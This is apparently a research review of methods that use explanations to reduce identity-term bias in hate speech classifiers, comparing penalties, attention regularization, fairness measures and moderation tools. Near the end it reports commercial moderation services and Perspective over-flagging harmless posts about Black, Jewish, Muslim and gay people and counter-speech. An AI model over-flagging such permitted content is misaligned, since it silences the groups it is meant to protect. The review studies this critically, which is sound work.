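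Jin and colleagues suggest a reason why the debiasing effect survives at all. After the first stage, the importance scores of identity terms are small and have small gradients, so small changes to the network's weights barely alter them. Early training on the new data therefore changes the scores little. Freezing everything except the final layer preserved the effect even better when the researchers moved from Stormfront to Gab, where disparity fell to 7.8, although F1 dropped to 45.4. In the other direction, freezing raised disparity to 8.2 and cut news accuracy from 81.2% to 64.6%.

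The approach failed more clearly with other biases. To reduce bias against African American English, the researchers penalized the words that its speakers used most. Applying the penalty directly slightly lowered accuracy on tweets in that dialect, from 78.8% to 76.6%. Transfer learning with the penalty raised accuracy to 80.3%, compared with 79.0% for transfer learning without it.

Explanation regularization did not work for gender bias, so the researchers switched to adversarial training, which alters the network until a second classifier can no longer detect gender from its internal representation. They then transferred the debiased model from predicting people's occupations to working out whom a pronoun refers to. The accuracy gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that defy them was 9.3 points, larger than the 8.0 points for a model with no debiasing or transfer.

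Treating several biases at once gave inconsistent results. When the first stage treated identity terms in Gab and dialect in a Twitter dataset together, a later Stormfront classifier had a disparity of 8.4, compared with 11.0 for the same transfer without penalties. Replacing Gab with Stormfront in the first stage and testing on Gab gave almost no benefit (12.3 compared with 12.4), and news accuracy fell. When the researchers added gender as a third bias, one version produced unusable pronoun models in five of six runs.

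### The word-list problem

All these experiments require someone to know in advance which words to protect. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) proposed a penalty that needs no word list and compared it with SOC in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*.

Their method uses attention, the mechanism by which BERT builds its representation of each word as a weighted mix of all the words in the text. The weights a_ij, which say how much word i draws on word j, add up to 1, so one can calculate their entropy:

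H_i = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

Entropy is high when a word draws on many others and low when it draws on few. In a four-word sentence, a word that weights all four equally has an entropy of about 1.39. A word that puts 97% of the weight on itself and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17. Attanasio and colleagues suspected that words with low entropy are the ones a classifier has overlearned, since it represents them in nearly the same way whatever the context. Their method, entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), averages the entropy over the words in each layer ℓ and rewards high values during training:

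L = L′ − α Σ_ℓ H_ℓ

They tested it on English and Italian tweets about women, labelled for misogyny, and on English tweets with many kinds of target. They again used template sentences to measure bias. For each identity term, they took only the sentences containing it and calculated the probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful one above a random harmless one. Their subgroup bias score is the average of these probabilities across terms. Guessing would score 50%, and higher is better.

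| Method | English misogyny, bias score | English misogyny, test F1 | Italian misogyny, bias score | Italian misogyny, test F1 | Many targets, bias score | Many targets, test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 71.0 | 69.6 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| SOC penalty | 78.1 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 80.3 | 56.2 | 76.5 |
| SOC penalty without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | 51.1 | not run | not run | not run | not run |
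| EAR | 80.1 | 70.9 | 48.6 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 83.1 |

On the English misogyny data, SOC improved the bias score by seven points but lowered F1 on real tweets by twelve. EAR improved the bias score slightly more without lowering F1. SOC scored higher than EAR on two related bias measures, 76.6 to 75.2, but its results varied much more between runs.

Attanasio and colleagues deleted "woman" and "women" from the SOC list, which came from the 2020 Gab experiments, to simulate a list that misses a group. The bias score fell below plain BERT's, which supports the concern about groups missing from the list. The drop in F1 to 51.1 is harder to explain. The remaining words, such as "islam" and "mexican", are presumably rare in tweets about women, so the penalty would have had little effect and the classifier should have performed much like plain BERT. Some of SOC's poor results may therefore come from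 unstable training or unsuitable settings in this comparison rather than from the idea itself.

For Italian, the researchers translated the word list with Google Translate. SOC scored slightly worse than plain BERT on both measures, but every bias score, including EAR's, was below 50%. No method distinguished hateful from harmless template sentences in Italian, so EAR's advantage there is a small gain in ordinary accuracy.

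The results on many targets need similar care. SOC did badly on bias, at 56.2 against plain BERT's 69.4, and EAR did well. But 88% of the tweets in that dataset are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of about 82 on the averaged measure in the table. EAR's 83.1 is only about one point higher.

EAR also helps identify words that a classifier may have overlearned. These are the words with the lowest entropy in a classifier trained without any penalty. For the English misogyny data, they included "girls" and several insults, but also "shut" and "trying", which someone compiling a list of identity terms would be unlikely to include.

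### Training on the reasons people give

A word list can tell a classifier only that certain words should matter less. In March 2021, Ren's group tried to make that feedback richer. *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) let annotators describe in sentences what was wrong.

In their setting, someone has a trained classifier and wants to use it on a new kind of text that has no labelled examples. Annotators see a new text with each word coloured by its importance score. In one example, a hate speech classifier has missed a post that calls Sweden a failure. An annotator might advise that "Sweden" should be neutral and "failure" should count more towards hate. The annotator also describes the pattern (for instance, that one word modifies the other) and gives the correct label.

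A parser turns each explanation into a logical rule, which a program then matches against unlabelled texts. The matching can be loose. An explanation about "more distressing than attractive" also applies to "more depressing than entertaining", because the program recognizes near-synonyms. In this way a few explanations produce advice for many texts, and training minimizes

L = L′ + α (L_attr + L_inter)

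L_attr pushes the importance of single words towards the advised values. L_inter does the same for interactions, meaning the importance that words have together beyond what they have separately. With L_inter, an annotator can explicitly ask for an interaction between an identity term and a hostile word. Under the 2020 penalty, which used SOC, that interaction might survive, but only as a side effect of sampling.

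Yao and colleagues report better performance on the new text and less bias against identity terms across three pairs of datasets covering hate speech and sentiment. Because the matched texts also receive the annotators' labels, some of the improvement in performance may come from those labels rather than from the advice about words.

A year later, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), with Ren as last author, studied the opposite use of the penalty in *ER-TEST*, to encourage a classifier to rely on certain words. Annotators highlight the words that justify a label, and the penalty grows as the model's importance scores depart from those highlights. The researchers compared several versions of this training on familiar data, on unseen datasets, on slightly altered texts that should get a different label, and on artificial sentences that test one skill at a time.

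The penalty made almost no difference on familiar data. With one of the better versions, accuracy on the film reviews used for training was 94.1%, against 94.2% without the penalty. It often helped on unseen data, where the same version raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on longer film reviews. Other versions did worse than using no penalty. General lists of positive and negative words worked about as well as individual highlights on the unseen reviews, but worse on the artificial sentences.

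Joshi and colleagues also found that 30 minutes of highlighting improved accuracy on unseen reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling new ones. The evidence is limited, because the half hour of highlighting covered only 16 reviews and the results are averages of three training runs.

The hate speech results appear only in an appendix and are less encouraging. The researchers trained on Stormfront with a list of identity terms and measured the gap in false positives with the same formula as in the transfer study. Four of the five penalties widened the gap on all three test sets. The squared penalty, for example, raised it from 1.11 to 2.18 on Stormfront and from 1.09 to 1.50 on Gab.

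The 2020 method also squared its scores, but it penalized only identity terms, so this is not quite a failed repeat of it. Here the researchers marked identity terms as unimportant and every other word as important, so the squared penalty also pushed the classifier to treat words like "the" as signs of its chosen label. The one version that narrowed the gap, called Order, requires only that the other words score higher than the identity terms, and the penalty is zero once they do. It cut the gap to 0.56 on Stormfront and 0.59 on Gab. On a third dataset, HatEval, the gap averaged 0.92 against 1.64, but results varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference.

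Highlights for individual hateful posts carry a different risk, because people often highlight the name of the group under attack. Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Rule By Example*, train hate speech classifiers with logical rules, some derived from such highlights. One rule fires whenever a post contains the word "queers". Such a rule makes the decision easy to explain, but it builds in the kind of association that the 2020 penalty was meant to weaken.

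The same tension appears in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, November 2025). In one post comparing refugees to rabid foxes, the annotators' highlights include "refugees" as well as "rabid" and "foxes". The method trains one of BERT's attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention weights) to concentrate its weights on the highlighted words whenever a post is offensive or hateful.

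On HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English posts with human highlights, the head scored 0.54 on a standard measure of overlap with those highlights, compared with 0.22 for the best earlier method. The new classifier's F1 was 0.68, close to plain BERT's 0.67. Its fairness looks mixed beside published results. It scored higher than plain BERT at catching hateful posts that mention a group (0.835 against 0.757) but lower at separating harmful from harmless posts among posts that mention one (0.714 against 0.762).

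However, Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the strength of the training signal from zero upwards, and the second of those scores stayed between 0.711 and 0.722. The shortfall was there even at zero, when the highlights had no effect, so it probably comes from some other difference in the setup. F1 hardly changed either. Removing the words that the trained head attended to lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for plain BERT's attention. The training therefore seems to have made the explanation look much more human but changed the decisions very little. The pattern was the same on 7,000 Portuguese comments, where overlap rose from zero to 0.72 and F1 from 0.90 to 0.91.

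With larger language models, researchers can put explanations in the training text. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (November 2025) fine-tunes Mistral on text with and without explanations to rate qualities such as how natural a text sounds. For two of the training sets, adding explanations reduced the error on five of seven test sets and increased it on the other two. This task is very different from detecting hate speech, and these figures measure only accuracy.

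## Can explanations make hate speech detection fairer?

The 2020 penalty is based on the assumption that a classifier with lower importance scores for identity terms will treat people more fairly. Whether that is true depends partly on the definition of fairness, and researchers mainly use two definitions.

Group fairness means equal error rates across groups. If a classifier flags 20 of 100 harmless posts that mention Muslims but only 5 of 100 that mention Christians, the 15-point gap is group unfairness. Individual fairness means the output stays the same when only the group named in a text changes. If "My Muslim neighbour is moving out" gets a hate probability of 40%, and the same sentence with "Christian" gets 10%, the 30-point difference is individual unfairness.

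A classifier can pass a test of individual fairness and still fail one of group fairness. Suppose it ignores the words "Muslim" and "Christian", so swapping them changes nothing. If harmless posts about Muslims mention war more often, and the classifier gives too much weight to words like "bomb", it will still wrongly flag more of those posts. Importance scores for identity terms are closely related to individual fairness because they also measure how the output for one text depends on the term, so they may miss a gap between groups entirely.

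### The objections

In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022), Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues reviewed research that used explanations to find or reduce bias in language software. They found only a handful of studies, including the 2020 hate speech paper. Nearly all were about hate speech, and most used explanations only to illustrate a bias with a few examples.

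Their first objection is that most explanations cover one decision, while bias is a pattern across many. Someone has to choose which texts to examine, so they must already suspect a particular bias. Even a clear example doesn't show how many other texts the same bias affects. The USC researchers partly avoided this problem by averaging SOC scores over a whole test set, which also found words outside their list, such as "mosques".

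The second objection is that group and individual fairness are both judged by outcomes, while an explanation describes how a classifier reached its decision. Researchers look for identity terms in the explanation and treat a classifier that doesn't rely on them as fair. Balkır and colleagues compare this to "fairness through unawareness", the much-criticized idea that a system is fair as long as it doesn't use a person's race or gender. Such a system can still disadvantage a group by using other information that correlates with group membership, as in the "bomb" example.

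### Necessary words and sufficient words

As with word removal, ignoring identity terms also discards useful information, since "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not. In a companion study, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore split importance into two scores:

- necessity: the probability that replacing the word changes the label from hateful to harmless
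- sufficiency: the probability that inserting the word changes the label from harmless to hateful.

For a good classifier, "women" in "I hate women" has high necessity and low sufficiency.

The researchers estimate necessity by replacing the word, often together with some of its neighbours, and recording how often the hateful label disappears. They estimate sufficiency by keeping the word, replacing other parts of the sentence and recording how often the label stays. The replacements come from a language model they trained only on harmless text, because an identity term might otherwise prompt it to write something hateful, and the resulting label would be attributed to the term. SOC's language model, by contrast, was trained on the classifier's own training text, including the hateful posts.

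They tested six BERT classifiers trained on three datasets labeled for either hate speech or abuse in general. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of short test cases built from templates such as "I hate [group]". The table gives the scores for "Muslims" in hateful sentences and the share of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims that each classifier wrongly flagged. The datasets are named after their first authors.

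| Training data and labels | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers have almost the same SHAP score, but one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores differ clearly. The Founta abuse classifier also had the lowest necessity scores, and it flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, such as one about not being able to stand cauliflower.

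This is a small test, and five of the six classifiers in the table have similar sufficiency and error rates. But the results for "women" show the same pattern. Three classifiers with sufficiency between 0.21 and 0.34 flagged 2% of harmless sentences about women, while two with sufficiency of 0.64 and 0.71 flagged 42% and 36%.

A weakness of the 2020 penalty is that it shrinks a single score instead of treating sufficiency and necessity separately. It would be better to lower the sufficiency of identity terms and leave their necessity unchanged, which SOC's averaging does indirectly at best.

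### Fairness and explanation quality

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, asked whether improving a model's fairness also improves its explanations, or vice versa. They trained RoBERTa models to identify the medical occupation in a short biography and to predict which article of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. They measured fairness by comparing F1 scores between men and women in the first task, and between cases against Eastern European states and other states in the second.

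Improving explanations did not reliably improve fairness, or vice versa. On the court cases, three methods that made the model base its prediction on a few selected paragraphs raised agreement with reference explanations from 48.8% to between 50.9% and 57.1%, but the fairness gap grew from 0.2 points to between 0.6 and 2.5.

In an experiment similar to the word removal ones, replacing names and gendered words in the biographies with neutral ones made gender much harder to recover from the model's internal representation (accuracy fell from 93% to 65%), but the gap between men and women widened from 2.0 to 4.2 points. When the researchers built an extreme training set in which every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man, neutral wording was the only one of four remedies that let the model recognize any male nurses. Hiding identity terms seems to help when they are the main source of error,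 but can do harm otherwise.

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about the 2020 method. Brandl and colleagues judged explanations by their agreement with reference highlights and by whether the selected text was enough to predict the label. They did not test whether lower scores for gendered words were associated with smaller gaps.

### A direct test

Another worry is that training a classifier to have low scores may hide its bias from the explanation method rather than remove it. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested for this and also evaluated three uses of explanations: finding biased predictions, choosing the fairest model and reducing bias in training. They cite the 2020 paper as a basis for the training experiment. Their 16 explanation variants include input occlusion but not SOC.

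They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and prompted three small language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The texts came from Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two sets of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The researchers studied bias by race (black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish), and left out comments with slurs for these groups. They defined individual unfairness as

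IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f over copies of x that name the other groups |

where f is the probability of the label that the model chose for the original text. If that probability is 60% for a comment about Muslims, and 90% and 80% for the Christian and Jewish copies, the unfairness is |60 − 85| = 25 points.

Individual and group fairness diverged here too. Including group-swapped copies in BERT's training data cut its average individual unfairness for race from 3.2 points to 0.5. But the false positive gap between the two groups rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in missed toxic comments rose from 10.0 to 18.5.

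To test whether explanations can help find biased predictions, the researchers took the largest importance score of any identity term in each comment, ignoring its sign, and correlated it with individual unfairness. For race in Civil Comments, input occlusion reached a correlation of 0.62 with BERT, or 0.66 without the signs, while SHAP reached 0.21. With Qwen3 4B, the best methods were gradient-based and reached 0.32, compared with 0.27 for occlusion.

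Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations detect bias effectively. That is a fair description of the BERT result, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage because blanking out an identity term is similar to swapping it.

The most faithful explanations were not the best at finding bias. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, did best on the faithfulness tests with BERT but had a correlation of only 0.40. SOC could therefore still be useful for finding bias, despite its weak results on deletion tests.

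In a small human study, annotators saw explanations of 48 predictions and rated how far each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 when the explanations used unsigned occlusion scores, but at only 0.12 when they used the gradient method that they found easiest to interpret.

Explanations did poorly at ranking versions of a model by fairness. Measuring individual unfairness directly on a separate set of comments worked better and often took less computation. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes how a model distributes importance across words, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. This is another reason to discount the 2020 changes in word rankings, which come from comparing two differently trained models.

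**Reducing bias in training.** The researchers trained models with penalties like the 2020 one. They chose the strength of the penalties by balancing accuracy against fairness on separate data. The gap in missed toxic comments shrank consistently for all three bias types, usually with little loss of accuracy. Individual unfairness fell for race, the accuracy gap fell for gender, and all the group gaps fell for religion.

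False positives, the main concern of the 2020 paper, improved less reliably, and the researchers do not list them among the main gains for race or gender. With two penalties based on Integrated Gradients, BERT's racial gap in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 points to 2.1 and 3.4, but its false positive gap rose from 1.0 to 3.3 and 3.7. The original false positive gap was small, so it had little room to improve.

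Combining the penalty with rebalanced or group-swapped data lowered individual unfairness further, in some cases almost to zero. But that comparison includes no accuracy figures, and a classifier that gave every comment the same score would also have zero unfairness by this measure.

The word list mattered less than might be expected. For gender, the researchers computed importance scores from five pronouns but measured fairness with 222 words for each gender. Detection hardly changed, and mitigation was only slightly worse. But pronouns are common and covered both groups, so this result doesn't show what happens when a list omits a group altogether.

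After reducing racial bias in BERT, the researchers repeated the detection test. Occlusion and most of the previously effective gradient methods still worked well. Attention scores became much less useful, especially when the debiasing penalty had used attention. A developer who trains with one explanation method should therefore check the result with another. The test covered only BERT and race, and it did not include models deliberately trained to conceal bias.

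The researchers also compared explanations against language models that judged Qwen3 4B's predictions on comments about race. They either asked the judge whether bias had influenced a prediction, or asked it to name the five most influential words and checked these for identity terms. A good judge would flag predictions with high individual unfairness.

| Judge | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
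|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, asked about bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, asked about bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 4B, naming five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, naming five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient scores, top half flagged | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The gradient scores separated fair from unfair predictions far better than either judge. When prompted about its own answers, Qwen3 4B flagged predictions that were fairer than the rest. Stronger judges might do better, as GPT-OSS 120B did when prompted directly.

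Wang and colleagues left out models that reason in writing before they answer, because the reasoning steps influenced those models' predictions more than the input text did. Importance scores for the words of a post may therefore be of little use for explaining such models' predictions.

### Current moderation systems

Commercial moderation tools have continued to over-flag identity terms. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too much speech that opposed hatred. They also missed hate expressed without slurs or identity terms. OpenAI's and Amazon's services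 did slightly better than the others.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models. Jigsaw's Perspective tool flagged 595 texts about gay people as hateful, but only 87 of them (about 15%) were. The 508 it wrongly flagged included one that began "Gay people are awesome".

Large language models used as classifiers show a different pattern. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models on HateCheck: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups, and compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six.

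Differences in false positives largely vanished. The differences in the full test suite came mostly from reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group use for themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full suite, so they can't have been heavily over-flagging every group.

The larger problem was missed hate speech against women. Hy4's miss rate for women was 8.3 points above its average for the other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points above. Hy4 often classified a hostile sentence about "women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about another group as hateful. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. A penalty that reduced the importance of the word "women" could make this error worse.

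HateCheck's short sentences are easier to classify than real posts, on which small language models still showed large gaps between groups in 2025. On Civil Comments, Wang and colleagues measured a false positive disparity of 21.1 points between religions for Qwen3 4B. An instruction not to rely on religious stereotypes cut the disparity to 4.7 points and raised accuracy by three points. For Qwen3 8B, the same instruction reduced the disparity from 42.1 points to 28.6.

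Models can also tie hateful expressions too closely to their usual targets. If most training posts containing "parasites" are about immigrants, a classifier may miss the insult when it describes someone else. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, found that labelling the target and the insult separately in each training post did not solve this. They generated about 364,000 artificial posts that paired every target with every type of hostile expression equally often.

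When trained on real posts to detect threats, Gemma 2 9B scored 73.8 on real posts but only 56.6 on balanced ones. When trained on a similar number of balanced posts, it scored 73.0 on real posts and 76.1 on balanced ones. Balanced data removes the misleading association before training, whereas the 2020 penalty is meant to suppress it during training.

### Explanations in words

Language models can also explain a moderation decision in a sentence or two, which raises the problem of judging whether the explanation is any good. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, average four scores between 0 and 1:

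- whether the explanation states a conclusion
- whether the words it quotes affect the prediction, measured for a hateful label by how much the probability changes when they are masked
- whether it names a protected group
- whether the label, the quoted words and the named group are consistent.

The second score is a form of input occlusion. Hu and Lee checked the method against three annotators' judgments of 600 GPT-4o explanations and reported strong agreement.

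A high score does not mean that the decision was fair. In 2020, BERT wrongly flagged the "black against black" news sentence. If a language model made the same mistake, quoted "black" as evidence and named black people as the target, and masking the word lowered the hate probability by 0.8, the explanation would score (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.95. It would score well because it accurately reported the model's reliance on an identity term.

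Wang and Song use written explanations more cautiously. They compare the reasons a model gives for the same sentence about different groups, without assuming that an explanation reveals the model's internal process. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hatred of women, its explanation described the sentence as a personal matter or as not targeting a group, although it cited protected status for at least one other group.

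*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanations on vocabularies of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek. When a post contains a listed term, a language model uses the term's possible meanings to classify that use as offensive or not. A second check looks for posts that attack a group without using a listed term. In a human evaluation, the combined system outperformed language models without the vocabularies. The 2020 method uses its list differently, giving less weight to the words on it.

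### Bias against speakers

These word lists all concern what a post says about a group. Lowering the scores of words like "black" and "Muslim" does not address bias against the people who write posts, such as speakers of African American English. Penalizing words typical of that dialect had little success in the 2020 follow-up.

Explanations may make this bias look reasonable. Balkır and colleagues point out that if a classifier flags a reclaimed slur, an explanation that highlights the slur will seem convincing to anyone who doesn't know how the community uses it. The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested also flagged reclaimed slurs too often. The text alone may not show whether a slur is being reclaimed. Liartis and colleagues tell their language model to allow for reclaimed language, but their test tweets include no information about who wrote them, so the model has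 to infer from the wording whether the writer belongs to the group.
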